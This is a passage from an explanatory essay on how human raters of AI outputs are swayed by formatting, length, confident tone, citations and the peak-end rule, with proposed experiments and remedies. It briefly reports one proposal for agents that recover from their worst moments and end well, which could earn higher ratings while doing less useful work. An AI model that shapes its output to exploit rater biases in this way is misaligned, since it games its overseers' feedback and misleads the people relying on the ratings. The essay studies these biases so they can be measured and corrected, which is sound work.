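Here d is the gap in value between the best and worst options on a feature, and g is a weight that increases with d. If g were the same for every feature, people would always pick the better option.

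Suppose g(d) = d, so the weight equals the gap. Layout makes a polished answer worth 3 points more than a plain one, but accuracy and brevity each make the plain answer worth 2 points more.

| Feature | Real advantage | Weight | Felt advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Polished answer by 3 | 3 | Polished answer by 9 |
| Accuracy | Plain answer by 2 | 2 | Plain answer by 4 |
| Brevity | Plain answer by 2 | 2 | Plain answer by 4 |
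| Total | Plain answer by 1 | | Polished answer by 1 |

The plain answer is better, but the rater prefers the polished one because its advantage is concentrated in a single feature. If the plain answer instead had a single advantage worth 4 points, it would feel like 16 points, against 9 for layout, and the rater would choose correctly. In this model, people choose wrongly when one large advantage competes with several smaller ones. When each option has just one advantage, they exaggerate the difference but still pick the better option.

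The model therefore does not explain the contract case by itself. The missing warning is the largest difference in value between the letters, so the model predicts it will get the most attention, but a careless rater overlooks it because finding it means reading the contract. To cover such cases, d would have to be the gap the rater perceives, which is zero for someone who never notices the warning.

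Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer developed a rival model, in which attention depends on proportional differences. A £10 gap between two bottles of wine stands out more when they cost £10 and £20 in a shop than when they cost £50 and £60 in a restaurant. Similarly, the difference between three headings and none should be more noticeable than the difference between twelve and nine. Kőszegi and Szeidl's model would give both differences the same weight if each heading were worth the same amount. Researchers could compare the two models by adding three headings to answers that already have different numbers of them.

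### How much vividness matters

Decades of psychology experiments have not reliably found vivid messages more persuasive than dull ones, which suggests that attention does not automatically give a feature more weight. A vivid message uses pictures, personal stories or concrete language where a dull one uses statistics or abstractions. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and judged the effect of vividness to be "weak if existent at all". Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, noted that vividness often made no difference to persuasion and could either increase or reduce it.

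A later meta-analysis, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016), is somewhat more favourable. It combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Vivid messages changed attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than dull ones, and intentions by 0.39. Without outlying results, the effects fell to 0.17 and 0.22. With an effect of 0.17, a random person who saw the vivid message would have a more favourable attitude than a random person who saw the dull one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

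The true average may be even smaller. Blondé and Girandola left out non-significant results when a study did not report the averages they needed, which probably removed some null findings. Their plots were also lopsided, which can happen when small studies with weak effects go unpublished. A statistical test for this publication bias fell just short of significance, and they concluded that the bias was unlikely.

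Vividness sometimes makes a message less persuasive. In one experiment, people who heard a concrete version of a recorded editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version. The researchers thought the vivid details had distracted listeners from the argument.

One of the negative findings may be a problem for AI ratings. Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments in which people judged vivid messages to be more persuasive than dull ones, although the vivid messages did not change their attitudes any more. Researchers have called this effect illusory. But raters are asked to evaluate messages, so someone who picks the more convincing of two AI answers is making the kind of judgement that vividness did affect, even if neither answer changes what they believe.

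A lack of competition for attention may also explain some of the weak results. Most persuasion experiments show each person either a vivid message or a dull one, so the two never compete. Taylor and Thompson found clearer effects when items competed for the same person's attention. *Bizarre Imagery as an Effective Memory Aid*, by McDaniel and Einstein, reports a similar pattern in memory. People remembered bizarre images better than ordinary ones when both kinds appeared in the same list, but not when each list contained only one kind. This supports the role of competition only indirectly, because remembering an image is different from overvaluing it.

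### What this predicts for AI ratings

These findings suggest that raters will overweight a feature most when two outputs visibly differ on it and their other differences are small, scattered or hard to see. This is an inference from research on houses, dictionaries, chocolate and memory. The California study is another reason for caution, because mentioning climate did not make students give it more weight.

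An experiment could test the prediction with the two contract letters. Researchers would tell every rater to consider layout only to break a tie. One group would compare the polished letter with the plain one, and a second group would compare versions of both letters with equally good headings. If more people in the second group chose the letter with the warning, the difference in headings must have influenced the first group more than the instruction allowed. The researchers would also have to check that the new headings had not made the warning easier to find.

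People probably give a feature too much weight even without a visible contrast between answers, though a contrast is predicted to make the problem worse. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, long explanations inflated people's confidence in an answer even though nobody had to compare two answers.

A visible contrast could also be useful if it draws attention to something important. Schkade and Kahneman note that focusing does less harm when people focus on things that matter. If a rater reads the plain letter's warning first, the same tendency that favours headings could favour the plain letter instead.

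## Comparing two answers: what raters overweight and what they miss

Suppose 60% of raters pick the polished contract letter. That figure doesn't show whether the headings persuaded them, because the two letters also differ in length and tone, and only one includes the warning. Researchers have two main ways to separate these influences. In a controlled edit, they change one surface feature of an answer, keep the content the same and check whether the ratings change. In a regression on votes, they use existing comparisons to estimate how closely each surface difference is associated with the result, after accounting for which models wrote the answers.

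### Changing one feature at a time

The headings experiment proposed earlier is a controlled edit. Before it starts, someone who doesn't know its purpose should check that the versions with and without headings make the same statements. Suppose raters are then randomly split into two groups of 500. One group compares the plain letter without headings to a rival, and the other compares the version with headings to the same rival. If the letter wins 50% of the time without headings and 58% with them, the best estimate is that headings raised its win rate by eight percentage points, with a margin of error of about six points.

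How many of those eight points are bias depends on how much the instruction allowed layout to count.

The same design works for features that raters tend to miss. The researcher deletes the warning about the notice period and measures how far the letter's win rate falls. If raters were told to pick the letter that serves the owner best, and deleting the warning lowers the win rate less than adding headings raises it, they are almost certainly giving headings too much weight relative to the warning. Wu and Aji planted errors that allowed a similar comparison between spelling and facts.

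### How a confident tone hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) first examined which errors affect a text's overall score. They collected 900 texts, most of them written by AI models, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowd workers marked whether each text contained each of ten kinds of error. Other crowd workers scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score.

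Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and "inconsistency" (misrepresenting information the user supplied) lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but these were the rarest, each appearing in fewer than 1% of texts.

Refusals are easier to spot than factual errors. The error checkers agreed closely about refusals (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely about factual errors (0.64). If they missed some factual errors and marked others that weren't there, their labels would understate how much real errors affect the overall score. So the study shows that an overall score is a poor measure of factual accuracy, but it doesn't show that raters noticed the errors and forgave them.

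Asking raters about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that a model had written for a different request. Workers reported more factual errors in these answers, even though an off-topic answer is no more likely to contain false statements and the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression early and that it influences their answers to specific questions.

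The second half of the study varied tone. The researchers produced 1,500 texts by giving models hidden instructions to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly, and other instructions to use simple or complex language. Separate groups of crowd workers rated the texts' quality, errors and assertiveness, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

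Crowd workers reported fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the researchers did. They underestimated error rates by about 5 to 8 percentage points for cautious texts and 17 to 22 points for assertive ones. Some of the difference between cautious and assertive texts could arise without bias, because the cautious texts tended to be shorter and had fewer errors to miss. But crowd workers reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts with no tone instruction, while the researchers found fewer. Having fewer errors to miss can't explain that, so tone probably changed which statements the workers believed.

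This is good evidence that raters gave a confident tone too much weight when they judged facts. It is weaker evidence about attention, because a rater might notice the tone and mistakenly reason that a confident writer has probably checked the facts. The error counts are also an imperfect standard, since the researchers who made them had designed the experiment and knew what they were looking for.

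The study also shows how easily changing an answer's tone can change its content. For a question about how to make sloe gin, one model's cautious answer included a disclaimer about its limited knowledge and gave instructions for ordinary gin instead. The assertive answer gave a sloe gin recipe, which raters would probably prefer whatever its tone. Cautious instructions also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main analysis of errors. Assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, but differences in content like these could account for much of that correlation. The error comparison is more convincing because it compares the crowd's judgement with a careful check of texts written under the same instructions.

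### Regression on votes

An editing experiment needs new texts and new raters, whereas a public leaderboard already has votes. In August 2024, LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena (now Arena), described how it used them in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The method, called style control, adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

log odds that A beats B = score of A's model − score of B's model + sum over features of (weight × style difference)

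LMSYS used four features: length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists.

1. For each vote and each feature, divide the difference between the answers by their total, (A − B) / (A + B). Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.
2. Rescale each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation, which makes the weights comparable.
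3. Find the model scores and style weights that together best predict the votes.
4. Rank the models by their scores alone, leaving out the style terms.

The table shows the weights that LMSYS estimated with different sets of features.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
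| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The weight on lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when length was added to the regression. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so a regression that omits length attributes some of its effect to lists. A small weight therefore doesn't prove that voters are indifferent to a feature.

### From a style weight to a win rate

Suppose the polished letter has 500 tokens and the plain one has 300. The relative difference is 200 / 800 = 0.25. Suppose also that this is one standard deviation, that the models behind the letters have equal scores, and that the letters have the same formatting. The log odds of the longer letter winning are then 0.249, which gives

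P(longer letter wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.249) = 0.56

The regression predicts that the longer letter will win 56% of the time instead of 50%. If it came from a stronger model that would win 70% of the time at equal length, the prediction rises to 75%. One standard deviation of extra bold text, with a weight of 0.019, raises an even chance of winning to only 50.5%. A letter that is one standard deviation ahead on all four features should win 58% of the time.

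Six extra wins in 100 can move a model many places up or down a leaderboard, because many models have nearly equal scores. On the usual rating scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of winning, a weight of 0.249 equals 43 points. In the June 2026 ranking on compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard*, only 11 points separated the 10th-place model from the 20th. Losing 43 points would drop the 10th-place model to 29th.

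Controlling for style changed some models' ranks on Chatbot Arena. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two models did not change rank. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its table lists that model in 6th place both before and after the full adjustment. On hard requests, the model rose from 4th to 3rd.

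Other leaderboards now make similar adjustments. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Voters notice slow loading even though it isn't part of the answer. Arena publishes code for a style-controlled leaderboard, and its July 2026 data included both raw and adjusted rankings.

The French site compar:IA turns style control on by default. Zilinskas and colleagues recorded its live rankings on 27 July 2026 with style control off and on. Turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many readers would find the adjusted order more believable, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this belief comes from what readers already think of the models.

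### What French voters reward

The compar:IA study extends the method to more features, including vocabulary and sentence structure. The table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were for each extra standard deviation of a formatting feature. All three columns control for which models wrote the answers. The last column uses about 10,000 fewer votes because some language measures were missing.

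| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

These percentages are changes in odds, so the changes in win rate are smaller. For example, an 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% win rate to 52.6%. The estimates for lists in the last column and for code blocks in the middle column are compatible with no association.

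Bold text had the most consistent association with winning, which was positive in all 14 subjects tested separately. The estimates ranged from 15.0% higher odds in education to 63.7% in politics, with law at 43.9%, although those for the smaller subjects had wide margins of error. This pattern fits salience bias, because bold text is designed to catch the eye. It also fits a simpler explanation, that good writers put the important words in bold and readers find this useful.

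Answers with more varied vocabulary, measured as the share of different words within each stretch of 50 words, had 16.8% higher odds of winning, a larger increase than for bold text in the same regression. Voters can't judge vocabulary without reading, so many of them were probably reading the answers. This is evidence against the idea that voters mainly reward what they see at a glance. They may have been responding to specific content rather than elegant prose, since technical terms also raise the measure.

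Surface features also left most votes unexplained. A regression on model identity and formatting classified 63.5% of votes correctly, and adding length and language raised accuracy only to 64.2%.

In the PRISM dataset, Chen and colleagues found that an extra standard deviation of length went with 5.56 more points out of 100 in the opening turn of a conversation, where people rated answers from different models. In later turns, where people rated two answers from the same model, it went with 1.84 more points. Differences between models can't explain this remaining association, but the longer answers may have contained more useful information.

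Chen and colleagues also counted phrases that expressed caution or a caveat. These had almost no association with ratings in the opening turn (0.05 points). A count of phrases doesn't distinguish a useful warning, such as the note about the notice period, from a routine reminder to consult a lawyer, which raters have good reason to ignore. The result could therefore mean that raters overlook useful warnings, but it isn't enough to show that they do.

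### Citations as a surface feature

Citations look like evidence even when no one opens them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examines how citations relate to preferences between AI answers to scientific questions. It uses two datasets, SciArena, which has 12,249 usable comparisons with votes from 102 researchers, and ResearchQA, which has 169 comparisons from a pool of 31 annotators with PhD-level training. The human judges in both could look up the cited sources.

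Hou and colleagues measured the number of citations and their diversity separately. An answer that cites eight papers once each scores 3 on their diversity measure, while one that cites the same paper eight times scores 0. The table shows the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, when each feature increases by one standard deviation.

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
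| Diversity of citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | not measured | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

In both datasets, people preferred answers with fewer citations but a wider range of sources. A large number of citations is easy to see, so if it swayed these judges, it counted against the answer. In contrast, the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* treated answers dense with references as better. Experts penalized mismatched citations, which suggests that they also notice some faults that are easy to miss, since finding a mismatch means comparing the text with the reference list.

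The ResearchQA figures warrant caution because all 169 comparisons were between the same two models, and the regression had no term for which model wrote which answer. If one model wrote longer and better answers, the estimated effect of length would include the effect of that model's other strengths. This could account for much of the 21-point effect.

In a controlled test run only on AI judges, Hou and colleagues also altered one answer's reference list and left its text unchanged. Giving the references false years or scrambling their titles lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses between references, which leaves the list looking normal, lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points. Running this test on people would show more directly whether raters check citations or only glance at them.

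### Do expertise and longer inspection help?

Experts seem better at catching errors, judging by Wu and Aji's results and the errors that Hosking and colleagues found but their crowd workers missed. It is less clear whether experts are also less impressed by surface features. The SciArena researchers showed no clear preference for longer answers, while three of the four AI judges favoured length by 9 to 11 points on the same pairs. But no lay people rated those pairs, and the ResearchQA annotators, who were also experts, showed the largest length effect of all.

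The closest evidence on whether longer inspection changes votes comes from the number of exchanges compar:IA visitors had before voting. About 11% of votes came after more than one exchange. In a regression with all the features, an extra standard deviation of bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning after a single exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds after several. The figure for varied vocabulary fell only slightly, from 16.2% to 13.7%.

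This would be expected if bold text matters most to people who have little else to judge by. But visitors chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions or more patience from the start. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how carefully anyone read. Zilinskas and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis and propose testing it by randomly adding or removing formatting and recording how long people look at each answer. A researcher could also randomly assign some raters to spend ten minutes on a pair of answers and others one minute.

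### Separating a liked feature from an overweighted one

Suppose voters on one site choose answers with headings because the headings help them find information faster, and voters on another site choose them because headings look professional. If answers with headings win equally often on both sites, the regression gives headings the same weight in both cases. Only the second group is making a mistake, but researchers can't tell that from the votes.

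Zilinskas and colleagues found that models that used more formatting also had higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This could mean that good models format well, or that formatting earned them votes they didn't deserve. LMSYS similarly warned that a model that explains its reasoning step by step may write longer answers and also be right more often.

Style control also assumes that voters respond to a model's usual style the same way they respond to variation around it. The regression estimates a style weight from that variation, then applies the weight to the usual style itself. But voters may like occasional bold text in a model that seldom uses it and ignore bold text in a model that uses it everywhere. If so, the adjustment takes too many points from the second model.

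A regression helps even less with what raters miss, because it covers only features that someone has measured. None of Arena's four style features concerns notice periods, for example. Termignon and colleagues, who run compar:IA, warn that some visitors may not read both answers carefully, and that comparing two answers can hide how factually complete each one is and how useful it would be in the long term.

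Researchers could get closer to measuring bias by collecting two sets of judgements on the same pairs, one from ordinary raters voting as usual and one from raters given the relevant documents, plenty of time and a precise instruction. They would then run the same regression on each set, with checked correctness added as a feature. If the weight on length were 0.25 for ordinary raters and 0.10 for the careful group, the extra weight, b, would be 0.15, enough to turn an even contest into a 54% win rate for the longer answer. Careful raters may also vote more consistently, which raises all their weights, so researchers should compare the ratio of the length weight to the correctness weight in each group.

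## Rating a long session: duration neglect and the peak-end rule

A rater comparing two letters can reread both before choosing. Rereading is harder with a conversation of forty messages, or with the work of an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps and may run for hours. The rater often has to give the whole session one score, largely from memory. *Evaluating the role of ‘Constitutions’ for learning from AI feedback* (2024) recruited 215 people online to compare whole conversations and give an overall preference. Because the conversations were long, each person also had to answer a comprehension question about every one. The answers could show that someone had read a conversation, but not how they had weighed its parts.

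Research on memory suggests that people rating a long session may weigh its parts unevenly. Duration neglect is the finding that an experience's length has little effect on how people judge it afterwards. The peak-end rule is the finding that these judgements reflect the most intense moment and the ending. The original experiments dealt with pain, disgust and pleasure, not AI ratings.

### The film clips and the cold water

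Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 people pleasant and unpleasant film clips. The viewers reported how they felt throughout each clip and gave an overall verdict when it ended. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, add that the clips had no plot and ranged from penguins at play to an amputation. Each clip had two versions, one three times as long as the other. A weighted average of the strongest and final feelings predicted the verdicts well, and adding the clip's length did not improve the prediction.

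In a second experiment, 96 people watched the same clips and ranked them by how much each had added to the pleasantness or unpleasantness of the whole experience. Some ranked the clips from memory. Others knew about the ranking in advance, and the researchers encouraged them to judge as they watched. A clip's length had little effect on its rank overall, and even less when people ranked from memory. Fredrickson and Kahneman concluded that people seem to average a few "snapshots" of an experience.

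Kahneman and colleagues then tested whether people would act on such memories. In one trial, 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. For most students, the extra 30 seconds still hurt, but less. The order of the trials varied. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

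The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, yet 22 of the 32 students chose it. In a second run, where students did not report their discomfort on a dial, 24 of 37 chose it, making two thirds across both runs. The choice seemed to depend on how much the discomfort eased at the end. In the first run, 21 students reported a drop of at least two points on the 14-point dial, and 17 of them chose the longer trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, six chose the shorter one.

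Seventeen of the 32 students recognized that the longer trial had lasted longer, nine reported no difference, and six thought it had been shorter. Their choices correlated only weakly with these judgements (0.16) but strongly with which trial they remembered as less uncomfortable (0.80). One student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Kahneman and colleagues attribute the result to attention, because the students had information about duration and did not use it, which would mean that duration is not a very salient feature of an experience.

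AI raters often judge a record of something that happened to someone else, and duration neglect and the peak-end rule also appear in judgements of this kind. In an earlier study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people read lists of discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly made every five minutes. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it only adds five more minutes of discomfort. The peak and final ratings together explained 94% of the variation in their judgements, and length explained only another 3%. When doctors and nurses judged their patients' discomfort during a colonoscopy, an internal examination of the bowel, their judgements also followed the worst and final moments. The judgements were unrelated to the length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes.

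### Experienced and remembered value

Experienced value is the total value of an experience, added up moment by moment as it happens. Remembered value is the judgement a person forms of it afterwards. The two can move in opposite directions. Donald Redelmeier, one of the researchers in the cold-water study, later worked with Kahneman on a randomised trial of 682 colonoscopy patients. For half of them, doctors left the instrument still for a short time at the end, which added mild discomfort. These patients had more total discomfort, but remembered the procedure as less unpleasant and were more likely to return for a follow-up.

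Something similar could happen with AI. For example, the shop owner might have a chatbot go through ten supplier contracts, one a minute. In a steady session, it finds the notice period in every contract. In an uneven session, it gives vague summaries except in the fourth minute, when it suggests a clever way to combine two suppliers. The table also includes a steady session that covers only five contracts. A careful judge scores each minute from 0 to 10 for how much it helped the owner. The peak-end score is the average of the best minute and the last one.

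| Session | Value of each minute | Total | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, ten minutes | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Uneven, ten minutes | 3, 3, 3, 10, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 37 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Steady, five minutes | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 | 6 | 6 |

The steady ten-minute session helped the owner most, but a rater who follows the peak-end rule prefers the uneven one. That rater also gives the two steady sessions the same score, although one included twice as much work.

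The peak-end score also depends on timing. If the clever idea had come in the last minute, the uneven session's total would still be 37, but its peak-end score would be 10. If the chatbot then worked for five more minutes, each worth 3 points, the total would rise to 52, but the peak-end score would fall back to 6.5. People made the same kind of judgement about whole lives in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, rating a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than one with some mildly pleasant years added.

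The example assumes that the careful judge scored the idea correctly. If combining the suppliers saved the owner thousands of pounds, that minute should score far more than 10, and a rater who remembered little else would be right to prefer the uneven session.

### How well the rule predicts judgements

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from research on the peak-end rule. The peak and end of an experience correlated at 0.581 with later judgements of it (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661), and so accounted for about a third of the variation. They predicted judgements better than the beginning or the least intense moment did, and duration had almost no effect.

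However, the average of the whole experience predicted judgements about as well as the peak and end. Experiences with high peaks and good endings usually have high averages, so it is hard to tell whether people remember the peak and end or keep a rough running average. The difference matters for ratings because someone who averages would correctly prefer the steady ten-minute session to the uneven one, by 6 to 3.7, but would still score the two steady sessions equally. The evidence for duration neglect is therefore stronger than the evidence that peaks distort judgement.

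Averaging does not fully explain why people reported that 2-5-8-4 was much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. The overall average falls only from 5 to 4.75, but the average of the peak and end falls from 8 to 6, which fits the large difference.

Endings may not have any special weight either. In 2016 the marketing researchers Stephanie Tully and Tom Meyvis reproduced results that look like an end effect, but found evidence that other processes caused them. They concluded that a moment does not count for more simply because it comes last. In AI work, though, the ending often matters for good reasons. The last few minutes of a programming session may show whether the program runs, and a rater should weigh that heavily.

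Ignoring duration can also be reasonable, and in 2000 Kahneman agreed with two of his critics that people are right to do so in many evaluations. Raters need something like an average to answer "How skilled is this assistant?" but a total to answer "How much did this session help?" If the instruction is only "rate the session", raters have to choose between the two.

Kahneman and the same critics did not expect people to ignore duration completely when something draws attention to it. Later experiments also found that people are more sensitive to the length of familiar experiences, such as a commute. A programmer who knows that a certain repair usually takes an hour may therefore mark an agent down for taking six, while a rater without that experience may not notice. Nobody seems to have compared these two kinds of raters.

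### What researchers have tested with AI

No study found so far has measured duration neglect in people's ratings of chatbots or agents. Several have tested related questions.

*MemUse* (2026) indirectly tested the peak part of the peak-end rule by checking whether one slow reply lowers a user's rating of a whole chatbot session. Across 1,270 sessions with 29 users, the longest delay in a session had almost no correlation with the session's rating (−0.012). Average delay had almost none either (−0.035), so users may not have minded waiting much. If so, their ratings cannot be used to tell whether the longest wait counted for more than the others. A better test would use something users cared about, such as a serious error in one reply.

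Ratings of individual messages can show changes that a single session score would miss. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), average ratings fell from 4.36 in the first five turns of a conversation to 4.12 from the fifteenth turn on. The chatbot may have become worse, since it also used its software tools less often late in conversations. The later average also comes only from long conversations, and the people who had them may have brought harder problems.

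Robotics researchers have thought more about time because they often ask people to compare trajectories, which are sequences of a robot's positions and actions. Most of their methods assume that a rater values each step separately and adds up the values. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, make this assumption but say it is justified by mathematical convenience rather than psychological evidence. They worried that people watching a video would give extra weight to its later and more intense parts, so they showed 62 people pairs of short clips side by side, looped continuously and with no time limit. They hoped this would partly offset the peak-end effect but did not test whether it did. Looping is also impractical for a session with three hours of agent work.

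Bewley and Lecue's experiments show another difficulty with giving a whole trajectory one verdict. The learning program has to infer which steps led to the verdict, and theirs spreads the credit evenly over all of them. In one task, an agent had to cross a maze to reach some food. In most of the clips where the agent entered the top third of the maze, it went on to reach the food, so the program learned to reward being anywhere in the top third. The trained agent got through most of the maze but had no incentive to finish. This could happen even if every rater had perfect judgement.

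Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested the adding-up assumption directly. They taught people a game in which a delivery van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep and pays a small cost for most moves. Fifty people then made 1,812 judgements about pairs of short clips. The usual model predicts these choices from the money earned during each clip. The researchers' alternative uses the clip's shortfall from perfect play:

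shortfall = value of starting position − (money earned in the clip + value of final position)

The value of a position is the most that a player could still earn from there. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Under the usual model, the first clip ranks higher because nothing bad has happened yet, while under the alternative, the second ranks higher because the car ends up safe.

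The alternative predicted people's choices better. On a measure of prediction error where guessing scores 0.69, it scored 0.57 and the usual model scored 0.62. The alternative typically gave a probability of about 57% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 54% for the usual model. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that people consider where a clip begins and ends as well as what happens in between. The final position is a good guide to what will happen next, so this result does not show an end bias.

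The two clips in each pair had the same length, so the experiment could not test duration neglect. Equal lengths also limit what the usual model can learn about time. Suppose each move costs the van $1. Adding $2 to the value of every move would raise both clips' totals by the same amount and leave the predicted choice unchanged. But each move would earn $1, so the best strategy would be to drive around forever. A developer who wants an agent to finish quickly therefore cannot rely on this model with equal-length clips, no matter how sensitive the raters are to time.

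Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested a hypothesis inspired by the peak-end rule, using 876 corrections made by 120 people supervising a robot arm. The hypothesis was that the robot's behaviour seems better and better up to a peak, then worse and worse until the person intervenes. The alternative was that it seems steadily worse all along. The steady-decline hypothesis worked better both for inferring what the person wanted the robot to do and for predicting when they would step in. In tuning runs, its timing predictions were off by 0.94 seconds on average, compared with 1.11 seconds for the peak-and-drop version.

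This result is evidence against one use of the peak-end idea, but only weak evidence against the rule itself. The rule concerns how people judge an experience after it ends, while Wang studied when people interrupt one. The peak-and-drop model also had to estimate where each peak was, which added another possible source of error.

Some developers already use the rule as a design principle. *Alignment in Time* (2026) proposes that long-running agents use their limited computing power to recover from their worst moments and finish well, instead of keeping every step equally good. Its tests use simulations and language-model agents, so they do not establish that people rate agents this way. If people do, such an agent could earn higher ratings while doing less useful work in the middle, as the uneven session did.

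Researchers could test duration neglect with a recording of one agent session. Some raters would see the recording up to the session's best moment, and others would also see the ten minutes of routine but useful work that followed. Both groups would score how much the agent helped in total. If the longer version scored lower, the raters would be penalising extra help. Researchers would have to tell raters that the agent worked in the background, because raters might otherwise reasonably deduct points for taking up the user's time.

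### Segments, samples and logs

One remedy is to divide a session into parts of equal length, score each one soon after reading it, and combine the scores by a rule chosen in advance. Adding the scores takes duration into account, while averaging them does not. A graph of the scores might also help raters who have to give an overall verdict. In laboratory experiments, Michael Liersch and Craig McKenzie eliminated duration neglect by presenting information as graphs instead of numbers.

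Scoring every stretch of a session takes a lot of time, and a stretch may make sense only once raters have seen a later one. An agent that spends ten minutes backing up a database looks slow until something fails an hour later. Raters need to know how the session turned out to score that backup fairly, but knowing the outcome may bias how they judge everything else.

Scoring a random sample of moments takes less time. A rater who scores three random minutes of the uneven session has a 70% chance of missing the clever idea. In that case the sampled minutes average 3, which gives an estimated total of 30 for the ten minutes. If the sample includes the idea, the estimate is about 53. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average to the true total of 37 (0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 53.3), so sampling works well across many sessions but poorly for a single one. It can also miss a rare, serious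 failure, such as a deleted file, so the team needs to search for those separately.

Sampling only the dramatic moments would be a mistake if the aim is to correct salience bias. *PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind for recording video game players' emotions. A model predicts where a player's feelings changed sharply, the player labels only those parts, and software fills in the rest. In a test with 25 people, the method reduced mental effort without lowering the quality of the labels. That may suit emotions, which change gradually between turning points. But an agent can make a serious error in a stretch that looks uneventful, and the software would fill in that stretch using the labels from the more dramatic parts around it.

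A log can record time without relying on anyone's memory, which is useful because developers have misjudged how much time AI tools save them. It can also count errors, corrections and the times a user had to step in. But it includes only errors that a person or program has detected, so a missed notice period might never appear. A simple count also gives a typo the same weight as a deleted database, so the team has to decide beforehand how much each kind of error matters.

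For several hours of agent work, a team could take the duration and known errors from the log, use random samples to estimate the quality of ordinary stretches, and have an expert check the finished product. The team should also tell raters at the start what they will judge, because length influenced Fredrickson and Kahneman's viewers slightly more when they knew about the ranking in advance. An overall score is still worth collecting as a measure of remembered value, but the team should store it separately from its estimate of how much the session helped.

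## Rating an output before its benefit arrives

Someone rating the two contract letters does so before either has been sent, so they have to guess when the owner will send the letter and how the supplier will respond. Most advice, code and ideas raise the same difficulty. Their value depends on what happens once people use them, so an immediate rating is partly a forecast.

Such a forecast can go wrong through salience bias, when a rater has all the relevant information but gives too much weight to the striking part of it. It can also go wrong when the rater lacks information, perhaps because nobody has it yet, or when the output has persuaded the rater of something false. Researchers have found large gaps between early ratings and later results in several kinds of work, but missing information and persuasion seem to explain more of those gaps than salience does.

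### Predicting how one will feel

Someone who rates a coaching session or a travel plan may have to predict how they will feel about it later. Psychologists call this affective forecasting. Many studies have found an impact bias, in which people overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect their feelings.

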